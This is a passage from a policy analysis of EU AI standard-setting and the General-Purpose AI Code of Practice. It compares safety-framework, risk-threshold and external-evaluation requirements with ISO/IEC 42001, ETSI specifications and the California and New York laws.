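The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025, but by that autumn several were well behind. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that on 30 September the technical boards that oversee CEN and CENELEC responded by postponing new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. At their meeting of 14–16 October, the boards also adopted what they called exceptional measures for the delayed standards.

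Normally, a working group agrees on a draft and sends it out for a public Enquiry, in which national bodies vote and anyone in a member country can comment. The group then deals with the comments, and the national bodies hold a Formal Vote on the result. Under the October measures, a small group of already active experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, which the working groups would then receive for information and final comments. A standard could also be published without a Formal Vote if the Enquiry vote was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the Enquiry would then have to wait for the next version. The aim was to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

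Leaders of several of the projects asked for the consensus process to be reinstated. They argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the standards bodies' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). CEN-CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the Enquiry remained open to everyone. The committee's chair drew up an implementation plan in response to the experts' concerns. By the plenary in Copenhagen that November, there was a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

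For the five firms, the measures make the drafting group's text closer to a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Normally a firm can get a clause softened by objecting during the comment stage, even if it could never win a vote. If comments are deferred to the next version, the firm can stop the clause only by persuading enough national bodies to reject the whole standard. The drafters could therefore demand more, up to the point where too many delegations would vote no.

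However, nothing in the public dispute shows that the boards wanted more demanding standards. They wanted to speed up the work, which their critics opposed because they wanted to keep control of the text. The drafters were also drawn from the experts already active, so the measures affected the procedure more than the choice of people.

Drafters agreed more easily on how a company should organise itself than on subjects where they might have to specify how accurate or unbiased a system must be. On 14 October, during that same board meeting, a working group unanimously agreed on its quality-management draft. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that this draft later became EN 18286:2026, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act. The fast-tracked drafts, where agreement was harder, dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias in high-risk systems, according to *Speed vs Safety*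 (2025) by the law firm CMS.

The lowest-common-denominator argument predicts that consensus drafting will push standards towards process requirements. But standards would also move that way if nobody knew how to measure bias, or if the experts drafting them doubted that it was their place to choose specific requirements.

### Other reasons to write a procedure

Davis and Schmidt (2025) write in *Standardised bias* that methods for detecting and reducing bias are far from settled, and that even technical specialists disagree about what bias is. Even a committee of disinterested scientists might therefore write "assess and document bias", because any numerical limit would be arbitrary. Frontier AI has a similar measurement problem, because nobody can yet use the results of a test with novices to estimate the risk of a real biological attack.

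Another explanation is breadth of scope, which is why Bisconti and Galisai left thresholds to standards for particular uses. Davis and Schmidt see a danger that the European standards will be either too vague to guide anyone or too prescriptive for the variety of systems they cover. ISO/IEC 42001 is broader still, since even a sole trader can use it. A €500,000 evaluation might be reasonable for a developer of frontier models, but it would be absurd for most of the standard's users.

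Some also hold that value judgements belong to legislators. Under the EU's approach to product law, the legislator makes the political choices and the standards body supplies technical solutions. Galvagna gives the example of the law on watercraft, which itself sets the maximum noise in decibels. The AI Act has no such number for most of its requirements. It requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", for instance, and leaves the committee to work out what that means. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, noted that the standards bodies would have to address "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. An engineer who declines to decide how much discrimination is acceptable may be doing so because that decision falls outside the job.

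Some of the process requirements that critics blame on the committee were already in the Commission's request for standards. The passage on datasets that Davis and Schmidt quote, for example, includes "procedures for detecting and addressing biases". A standard for quality management will also consist largely of management processes, whoever drafts it.

These explanations account for missing levels much better than for missing acts. A committee can require that an outside laboratory test a model, or that a company report an incident within five days, without a mature science of measurement or a decision about how much harm society should accept. If it leaves out such acts, the remaining possible explanations are cost and scope, and it could deal with scope by applying the rule only to the largest developers. ISO/IEC 42001 requires neither act and does not distinguish developers by size. This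 is some evidence for the lowest-common-denominator argument, although a management standard for any AI organisation may never have been a natural place for either rule.

Drafting history would be better evidence. If consensus removes specific practices, they should appear in early drafts but not in later ones, and the recorded objections should be about cost. If the problem is measurement, the objections should be about whether the test is valid, and firms that already pay for expensive evaluations should raise them too. If the objections are about who has the authority to decide, they should disappear once a law sets the required number.

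Outsiders can't currently make this comparison because the drafts are confidential and the minutes are not public. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about this secrecy to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in 2025. In November 2026 she asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

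The six fast-tracked drafts provide a test, though a weaker one, because their subjects stayed the same while the drafting procedure changed. If the final versions name more acts and levels than the working groups' last drafts did, that would be evidence that consensus drafting pushes standards towards process requirements. If they remain just as procedural, the subject matter becomes the more likely cause. The best test would be a consensus standard written only for general-purpose models with systemic risk, because it would cover nearly the same subjects as the Code.

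### Standards that name acts and numbers

Electrical safety standards show that a consensus body can set a numerical limit. IEC 60335-1, the international safety standard for household appliances, limits the leakage current of a portable appliance with an earth connection to 0.75 milliamperes, which a laboratory can check with a meter. IEC committees work under the same directives and voting rules as the committee behind ISO/IEC 42001. CENELEC, one of JTC 21's two parent bodies, adopts most of its standards from the IEC. Corporate Europe Observatory puts the share at 81% and treats it as a sign of industry's influence, but many of those standards contain numerical limits like the one on leakage current.

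The appliance committee had good physical evidence on which to base a limit. People begin to feel an alternating current at about half a milliampere, and at around ten they may be unable to let go of an object they are holding. The measurement is inexpensive and repeatable, and a kettle tested in Germany behaves the same way in Korea. Meeting the limit costs most manufacturers little, so the most each would pay to comply is probably similar and well above the actual cost. If so, even a manufacturer with a veto would have no reason to use it.

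ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, provides a closer comparison. In April 2025 it published TS 104 223, a specification of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems, which a full European Standard, EN 304 223, has since succeeded. TS 104 223 expands 13 principles into 72 more detailed ones. Some of these require specific acts that an outsider can check. For example, developers must publish a policy on how to report vulnerabilities to them, and when they share model components, they must also release cryptographic hashes, which let recipients confirm that nobody has altered a file. Others are process requirements, such as training staff and assessing threats.

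ETSI also seeks consensus. If its members can't reach it, a technical specification needs 71% of the weighted votes, and large companies' votes count for more than small ones'. The Commission left ETSI out of the AI Act work, reportedly because American and Chinese companies had come to dominate it. Yet ETSI's text is more specific than one would expect if corporate dominance were enough to make a standard purely procedural.

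ETSI had two advantages. Publishing hashes and accepting vulnerability reports were already normal in software security, so requiring them added little work for a competent developer. ETSI also started from a British government code of practice that already listed the specific acts. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in European standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that drafting often starts from an empty page and that participants with an existing policy can frame the discussion. The ETSI case suggests that a government can do this too.

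But ETSI's text requires the cheap acts and only recommends the expensive one. Developers *shall* have their systems tested as part of a security assessment, but they only *should* use independent testers. The text also sets no level of security that a model must reach. This fits the example of the five firms fairly well.

The payment-card industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, requires the businesses it covers to have an approved outside company scan their internet-facing systems at least once every three months, and to install patches for critical vulnerabilities within a month. However, PCI DSS isn't a consensus standard in the sense used here. American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the council that issues it. Merchants and other participants can comment on drafts, but the card companies keep control and enforce the rules through their contracts. They suffer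 when a shop loses card data, and they can stop a shop from taking cards. PCI DSS therefore supports the critics, because the card companies made outside testing compulsory without needing the consent of the businesses that would pay for it.

Frontier AI lacks most of these conditions. Its worst harms are rare or have never happened, so there is no equivalent of the data on electric shocks, and developers differ widely in what they already spend on evaluation. No group of customers both bears the losses and can shut a careless developer out of the market. Information security is the exception, because much ordinary practice carries over from other software. This probably helps explain why ETSI found specific rules there.

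### What consensus is for

Professional standards writers tend not to see a procedural text as a failure. Peter Brown, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, argues that standards were never meant to be at the disposal of regulators. They provide common terms, agreed processes and guidelines, and regulators or business partners can then test conformity against them. On this view, a standard on managing AI risk succeeds if buyers and suppliers in different countries mean the same thing by "risk assessment".

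Brown attributes the worldwide acceptance of standards to the consensus model, which also gives credibility to procurement contracts and trade arrangements. He warns that standards made without an open process could conflict with World Trade Organization guidelines on technical barriers to trade. The October decision led SC 42, the international AI committee, to pause its parallel work with the Europeans, and companies that operate in several regions faced the prospect of diverging benchmarks. A presentation in the Council of the EU's document register calls consensus and the inclusion of different views crucial to good standards, but acknowledges that they take time and that many of the committee's experts were new to drafting.

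Wide acceptance is a good argument for a low minimum requirement, but a rather poor one for having no minimum at all. If appointed experts demand a €3 million evaluation in a voluntary code, D and E can accept it and the other three firms stay out. A consensus standard that requires a €500,000 evaluation could bring in B and C as well. Four modest evaluations may prevent more harm than two thorough ones if the main danger comes from developers that would otherwise test very little. The discretionary clause gets all five firms to sign, but it doesn't change what any of them spends.

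The Commission seems unwilling to wait for consensus in every case. On 6 October 2026 it proposed a regulation that would cut the average time for developing a standard from about six years to four and allow greater use of alternative technical specifications, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). Parliament and the Council still have to consider it. A less drastic option might be to split the work, as the EU does for watercraft. EU law sets the noise limit in decibels and an ISO standard describes how to measure the noise, so the standards committee never had to agree on the limit.

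## Must companies publish a safety framework, and who decides what it says?

The Code's first commitment requires each signatory whose models carry systemic risk to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and give the AI Office the full text. The company never has to publish more than a summary, and sometimes it doesn't have to publish anything. It decides most of the framework's content, including the level of risk at which it would hold a model back.

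### What a framework must contain

Measure 1.1, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code, requires a high-level description of how the company assesses and limits systemic risks. The framework must also include:

- *trigger points*, the moments at which the company will run extra, lighter tests on a model, with reasons for choosing them;
- *risk tiers*, levels of capability or risk that help the company decide whether a model's risk is acceptable;
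- a high-level description of the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- a forecast of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far;
- the people or bodies responsible for managing the risks;
- the process for updating the framework.

A trigger point might be a date, a stage of development or an amount of training compute. A company could test after every fourfold or tenfold increase in compute, as long as it justifies the choice. The forecast may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must state its assumptions. The framework must also describe whether and how governments or other outsiders influence the company's decisions to proceed with a model. A company that takes no such advice can write that in the framework.

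The timing rules are more exact. A company must confirm its framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and at least two weeks before release. A framework is confirmed when it has the approvals that the company's own governance procedures require. If the company notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release the model on 1 May, it must confirm the framework by 29 March. Under Measure 1.4, it must then give the AI Office unredacted access within five business days.

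Measure 1.2 requires the company to follow the framework it has written. Before release, it must identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat these steps.

Under Measure 1.3, the company must assess the framework every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that the company isn't following it. The assessment must list any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why.

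The AI Office can check the dates, the changelog and the existence of a forecast without judging whether the company is safe. These are specific practices, and ISO/IEC 42001 requires neither the forecast nor a report to a regulator. The forecast may be the most useful of them, because the AI Office can later compare it with what happened. A company that repeatedly reaches its next tier years earlier than it forecast probably doesn't understand its own models very well. But Measure 1.1 doesn't penalise bad forecasts. The parts of the framework that determine how safe a model must be are also much less exact.

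### Who gets to read it

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summarised version of their framework "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the company makes the first judgement and the AI Office can dispute it.

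One could argue that publication is nearly always necessary, because outside researchers can't find mistakes in a framework they haven't seen. Under the Code, readers should interpret its measures in light of their purpose, which supports this argument. But the drafters chose to add a condition rather than write only "Signatories will publish a summary." A company could also reply that the AI Office has the full text and that its staff can find the mistakes.

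A company doesn't have to publish a summary if all of its models are *similarly safe or safer models*. Such a model must score no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must have either been through the full assessment or been on the market before July 2025, and the company must know enough about it and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A company at the frontier can't rely on this exemption for long, since each new flagship should be more capable than the last.

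California and New York have passed laws requiring some AI companies to publish a safety framework. California's SB 53 applies its framework rules to *large frontier developers*, which train frontier models and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) requires each of them to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. New York's RAISE Act uses the same words (New York State Senate, *Transparency requirements*, 2026) and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

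| | The Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A summary, where necessary | The framework, with any redactions explained | The framework, with any redactions explained |
| What the authority gets | The unredacted framework within five business days | The published framework | The published framework |
| Detail required | A "high-level description" | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten topics |
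| Regular review | Every 12 months | Every year | Every year |
| After a change | A changelog for every update, sent to the AI Office | The new text and a justification, published within 30 days if the change is material | The same as in California |

The ten topics include capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights, third-party risk assessment, and risks from models that a company uses internally. Neither state sets a threshold or says which safeguards suffice. A developer must describe how it approaches defining thresholds, and the California statute adds only that these "may include multiple-tiered thresholds".

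The California legislature made the law less specific during drafting. An earlier version required developers to publish a protocol describing their testing procedures "in specific detail", according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The final text requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the topics listed. The legislature didn't need consensus among developers, so this change counts a little against the view that consensus committees are the main cause of vague rules, although companies can lobby legislators too.

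Some New York legislators want the state to decide more of what frameworks say. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which Senator Gounardes introduced in May 2026, would have a state office set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The RAISE Act has no equivalent, and until a regulator sets such standards, each company decides what its framework should require.

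Both state laws make a company's own promises binding. In California, a large developer is liable if it fails to comply with its own framework, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.15* (2025). If it promises in its framework to test every three months, missing a test breaks the law. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their promises, but also to make fewer of them. Legal advisers will tend to prefer "we test regularly" to "we test every three months", because a breach of the first is much harder to prove.

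Anthropic seems to have separated its voluntary promises from its legal duties. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's main published framework for catastrophic risks, says that Anthropic will address any additional or different regulatory requirements in separate documents. The framework Anthropic gives the AI Office may therefore differ from the one most people read.

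### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Under Measure 4.1 of the Code, risk tiers must be measurable and must refer to what a model can do, though they may also use other measures, such as estimates of risk. They must include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. The Code requires tiers for the four risks it names: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

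The Code requires a framework to include a tier that the company's models haven't reached. A company whose newest model has passed its highest tier must therefore add another and decide what safeguards it would require. This prevents a framework from becoming obsolete without anyone noticing. But the Code doesn't specify how far above the current model the new tier should be, or how strong its safeguards should be.

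The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method ensures that risks are acceptable. The decision must include an "appropriate" safety margin to allow for errors in testing, later improvements in the model and the failure of safeguards. The word "appropriate" leaves the company a good deal of discretion.

The two developers from the ISO/IEC 42001 example, whose models raised novices' success rate by 15 percentage points, show how this works. One had set its limit at 10 points and the other at 25. Under the Code, each would compare its limit with

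measured increase + safety margin.

The stricter developer has already passed its limit, whatever margin it chooses. A margin of 5 points gives the other developer a score of 20, which is below its limit, but a margin of 12 gives it 27, and it has to treat the tier as reached. The AI Office can therefore question both the limit and the margin, and the Code requires a written justification for each. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires criteria, but it doesn't require a safety margin, and no regulator reads the company's reasons. Under both documents, the company chooses the numbers and may not use any.

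Measure 4.1 is therefore mostly a process requirement, with some specific rules about the form the answer must take. It isn't a performance requirement, because it doesn't set a maximum level of risk for all signatories.

### Two companies' biological thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed the Code and published thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. Each company has a lower threshold concerning amateurs and a higher one concerning new kinds of weapon.

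Anthropic's lower threshold covers a model that can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Its higher threshold covers a model that can replace the scarce experts, perhaps a few hundred people, whose help a novel weapon would otherwise require. With such a model, a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs could design and use a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19.

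The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls the lower level High and the higher level Critical. A model reaches High if it gives people with a basic relevant technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can produce a regulated or new biological threat without human involvement when connected to laboratory equipment.

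The companies would probably classify some models differently:

| What the model can do | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Help a science graduate make a known agent, but not use it effectively | Probably below the lower threshold | High |
| Help the same graduate carry out an attack that could be catastrophic | Lower threshold | High |
| Run a laboratory that produces a known, regulated pathogen without human help | Probably the lower threshold only | Critical |
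| Let a team of recent PhDs develop a new pandemic agent without a leading specialist | Higher threshold | Probably Critical |

The entries in the first row differ because Anthropic's wording includes deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's covers only creating the threat. In the third row, OpenAI counts full automation as Critical even if the pathogen is already known, whereas Anthropic's higher threshold requires a novel weapon. The classifications are interpretations of the two texts, and the companies' experts might disagree.

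Both sets of thresholds refer to capabilities, as Measure 4.1 requires, and each has a higher level that can serve as the unreached tier until a model crosses it. It is less clear whether the thresholds are measurable, because neither company says how large an improvement in a novice's performance would count as "significant" or "meaningful". Anthropic writes that it can't yet give very specific details in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. In February 2026 it also admitted in its policy's version history that ruling out a different threshold, for automated AI research, required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026).

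The Code's glossary doesn't define "measurable". If the word means that the company must name a test and a passing score in advance, neither company's published wording is enough, though the version the AI Office receives could contain more. If it means only that tests can provide evidence about whether a model has reached the tier, both probably comply. The second reading seems more likely to prevail, since the Code elsewhere accepts qualitative risk estimates such as "moderate" or "critical". Under that reading, both companies could satisfy Measure 4.1 while treating the same model differently.

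More exact thresholds are possible. One of Anthropic's tests for automated AI research is whether the rate of progress has doubled. If models normally become 9 times better in a year by the company's measure of effective scale, a doubled rate would mean two years' progress in one, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. The company must then decide whether automation plausibly caused the increase, which again requires judgement. For biological weapons, even measuring the change would be hard, given the lack of data on real attacks.

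The safeguards attached to a tier matter as much as where its threshold is set. At its higher biological threshold, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its present ones, extended to more uses of the model. In a separate column, which it aims to follow but doesn't promise to, it recommends that all developers make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers wouldn't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require security close to the fourth of five levels that RAND, an American research organisation, has defined for protecting model weights.

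### Can a signatory loosen its framework?

Anthropic separated its promises from its recommendations in February 2026. Its earlier policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks below acceptable levels. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the original promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

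Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced this with company plans, recommendations for the industry, and commitments that depend on what competitors do. Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If careful developers paused while others went ahead, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. In April the company clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, though that is much weaker than a promise to pause.

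Under Measure 1.3, a signatory may weaken the safeguards for a threshold or delete a promise from its framework, provided that it records what it changed and why, and sends the new version to the AI Office. The main limit is that the framework must remain "at least state-of-the-art". The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice, and best practice as what providers of these models accept as best. If most leading companies dropped their promises to pause, the standard for best practice would drop too, and it would be harder to show that any one company's framework was no longer state-of-the-art.

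Measure 4.2 is a stronger limit. It allows signatories to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must first make the risks acceptable, with further safeguards and a new assessment, and must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. Anthropic could remove its own promise to pause, but as a signatory it is still committed to pausing under the Code.

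However, that rule depends on the company's own criteria. For example, a company's framework might treat a model as unacceptable unless its weights are safe from organised criminals. The company could then revise the framework so that a model is acceptable if its security is as good as that of competing models. A forbidden model could then become permitted with no change in its security, and the company would have complied with "only proceed if acceptable" both before and after the revision.

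The AI Office could reject the revised criteria. Measure 4.1 requires the signatory to justify why the criteria ensure that the risk "stemming from the model" is acceptable, and this wording concerns the signatory's own model rather than what competitors might do. A company could answer that its model adds little risk if equally dangerous models are already available. That argument is reasonable in some cases, and the Code uses a version of it to exempt a model from the security commitment if a more capable model's weights are already public. It is much less convincing for a company at the frontier, whose model gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere.

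Version 3.0 may not have breached the Code. Anthropic may use different criteria in the document it gives the AI Office, and its published policy still contains plans for safeguards at every threshold. But the case shows that a company can weaken an important commitment while following the Code's rules on updates, and that the regulator can stop this only by judging the company's reasons for the change.

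There are good reasons to let companies loosen their frameworks somewhat. If they never could, they would promise less at the start and be unable to correct badly drawn thresholds. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It said the delay had allowed better tests, so it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval might well have improved the evaluations, but it also doubled the time in which a dangerous capability could develop between them.

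The frameworks also change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so an annual review would have missed several. Some changes strengthened the policy. In April, for example, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. In May it revised the threshold for novel weapons to track the threat more closely.

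The public is more likely to learn about such changes through the American laws. Under the Code, companies give the changelog to the AI Office, while California requires a large developer to publish any materially modified framework and its justification within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the California law doesn't define "material modification". Dropping a promise to pause would surely count, but a small change to a threshold's wording might not, even if it allowed the developer to release its next model.

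### What signatories have published, and how it scores

The European Commission's regularly updated web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) listed 21 signatories of the Code in September 2026, plus xAI, which has signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. Not all of them need a framework. Providers with no systemic-risk models may also sign the chapter, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

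At least seven signatories have published a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. Several of these frameworks are older than the Code, so they are weak evidence of its influence. Measure 10.2 now matters less for the largest American companies, because SB 53 already requires them to publish. It matters more for a European company with revenue below $500 million, which could be free to publish nothing if it judged a summary unnecessary.

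SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' frameworks in late 2025, including those of all seven signatories. It used 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, covering how companies identify, analyse, evaluate and treat risks, and how they organise responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The most common gaps included a lack of numerical limits on acceptable risk and of clear thresholds for pausing development.

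These scores predate Anthropic's version 3.0, and they depend on what SaferAI chose to count. A company that published little but managed its risks well would score badly. Measure 4.1 doesn't require a numerical limit on risk, so a signatory could lose marks for not setting one and still comply with the Code. But SaferAI calculated that a company could reach 52% by combining the best practices already in the twelve frameworks. If "state-of-the-art" means at least the best of what companies already do, every framework in the study fell well short of it.

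## Must companies let outsiders evaluate their models?

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* normally requires signatories to have outsiders test a model before release (Appendix 3.5) and to give outsiders free access to it afterwards (Measure 3.5). Both are specific practices of a kind that ISO's risk management standards rarely include. To check whether an outsider tested a model, the AI Office doesn't have to decide whether the model is safe. It's much harder to check whether the outsider had enough time, information and access to find anything.

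### Testing before release

Appendix 3.5 applies whenever a company must carry out the full risk assessment, which is always required before release. For a company's most capable models, it can apply again with each six-monthly update, although the company needn't repeat work that is still appropriate. The outsiders' tests are in addition to the company's own. They must cover each systemic risk, so a model that raises both biological and cyber risks needs evaluators who know both fields.

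An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company or its subsidiaries and associates, and if it reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. The Code sets no limit on what share of its income an evaluator can earn from one company before it becomes financially dependent. A testing firm that earned 80% of its income from one developer would surely count as dependent, and one that earned 5% probably wouldn't. The AI Office has invited experts to a workshop on more exact requirements for independence and qualifications, according to the European Commission.

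Evaluators also need significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. Appendix 3.4 lists example qualifications for evaluation teams, such as a relevant PhD, three years' work in the field, or having developed a widely used evaluation method.

In return, the company owes its evaluators:

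- adequate access to the model, which may include its internal activations, its raw outputs, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request), relevant training data and earlier test results;
- time to design, run and analyse the tests;
- enough computing power and engineering support to repeat tests and fix faults that make the model look less capable than it is.

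The Code gives only one number here, in its provision on time. It offers "at least 20 business days" as an example of what suits most risks and methods, not as a minimum. A company could allow ten days if the evaluator was rerunning an existing automated test, and 20 might be far too few for a new trial with human volunteers. But a company that allowed five days for a new biological evaluation would have to explain why its case was unusual.

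The company may not store or analyse evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise it could learn the questions and train the model to pass, which would make the evaluators' next test much less informative.

Appendix 3.5 fails the level test because a company can release a model even after a bad report from outside evaluators. The company only has to explain whether and how the evaluators' input affected its decision and include any available reports from them, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. Both go in its Model Report, the document on risks and safeguards that it gives the AI Office.

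### When a company can skip the test

A company doesn't need an outside evaluation for a given risk if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model. Suppose the reference model scores 70 on a test of general ability, 52 on a biology test and 40 on a cyber test, and a new model scores 70, 51 and 48. The company can probably claim the exemption for biological weapons, provided it knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. It can't easily claim the exemption for cyber offence, because an 8-point increase is hard to call minor, so it would need an outside evaluator for that risk only.

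The Code doesn't define a minor increase. If the new model scored 72 for general ability instead of 70, the company could probably argue successfully that the extra two points don't materially change the biological risk. But it must also leave a safety margin for measurement error. If the biology test is accurate only to within three points, the new model's slightly lower score is weak evidence.

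The AI Office would have a good argument against a company using this exemption again and again, with each release serving as the reference for the next. If each release scored two points more than the last, five releases would add ten points without any outside evaluation. But a reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and the Code describes the steps that an exempt model skips as parts of that assessment, so a model that skipped outside testing arguably doesn't qualify. A model released before July 2025 doesn't need a full assessment to serve as a reference, but models that old are now well behind the frontier, so they mostly help companies with small or cheap releases.

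The company must justify in its Model Report both that the reference model qualifies and that the new model is similarly safe. If the reference model no longer qualifies as of 1 March 2027, perhaps because someone discovers a serious flaw in it, the company has until 1 September to find another reference model or carry out the steps it skipped.

The other exemption is for companies that fail to appoint a qualified evaluator. They must have searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators they identified.

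Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June 2027. A call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks, ignoring public holidays and contract negotiations, so the call would have to open by 6 April. If it opened on 4 May, it would end on the day of release, leaving no time for testing beforehand. The company shouldn't be able to defend this by pointing out that its call lasted as long as the one in the Code's example, because a search that ends on release day isn't early.

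A narrow reading is more likely to succeed if the company searched in good time. The company can reject an evaluator who won't protect its trade secrets, even if nobody else applies. It might also find a suitable evaluator but fail to agree on a fee. The final text seems to excuse this too, because it covers companies that fail to "appoint" an evaluator, whereas the third draft covered those that failed to "identify" one.

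A company that relies on this exemption must explain in the Model Report how it met the conditions. It must also allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it chooses how much to allow. For example, the developer whose limit was a 25-point rise in novices' success rate, and whose own test showed a 15-point rise, could increase its safety margin from 5 points to 8 to account for the missing evaluation. The total would be 23 points, which is still below the limit, so it could release the model.

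### Access after release

Testing before release depends on what the company and its chosen evaluators think to examine. Under Measure 3.5, other researchers can look for problems once the model is on the market. The company must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must also be able to read each version's *chain of thought* (the reasoning a model writes before its answer), if it has one.

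Access to the version with the fewest safeguards matters because evaluators can't tell what a model can do when it refuses to answer. A researcher who asks the public version for help with a pathogen may learn only that it declines. Someone who stole the weights could remove that behaviour, so the researcher needs to see what the model would answer without it.

The company can provide access through an online interface, on its own hardware or on the evaluator's premises, or by publishing the weights. It chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria, which can be stricter for access to the less protected version. Small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for help.

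The code doesn't define an "adequate number" of evaluators. The AI Office can check whether a company has published criteria and given any evaluator access, but it can't decide whether three evaluators are enough without judging how much scrutiny the model needs. A company also doesn't have to give access for a risk if its model is similarly safe to a reference model on that risk.

Companies may not retaliate legally or technically against these evaluators for their tests or publications, such as by suing them or closing their accounts. The evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

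Under that procedure, the company may not normally delay publication for more than 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings. A longer delay has to be exceptionally necessary, for instance because the findings would help attackers. This is one of the easiest rules in the chapter to check, since an evaluator knows when it told the company and when it was able to publish.

The ban on retaliation and the 30-day limit appear in Measure 3.5, but Appendix 3.5 has no equivalent, so someone who tests a model before release depends mostly on the contract. The Code lets these evaluators control the publication of reports included in the Model Report, but only within existing confidentiality obligations, which the company may have written.

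### How the drafters changed the duty

The first draft of the Code required "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office and suitable third parties, as quoted in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The experts then rewrote this requirement several times.

| | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
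|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing before release | Required only where the model might add new risk or the company lacks expertise or information | Required for every identified systemic risk, unless an exemption applies | Required for every identified systemic risk, unless an exemption applies |
| Search for an evaluator | A "good faith effort" | For example, a public call of at least two weeks | For example, a public call of 20 business days |
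| Increases in benchmark scores | Not addressed in the measure | None allowed for a similarly safe model | Minor increases allowed if they don't materially raise the risk |
| Normal limit on delaying publication after release | 60 days, as a possible indicator | 30 days | 30 business days |

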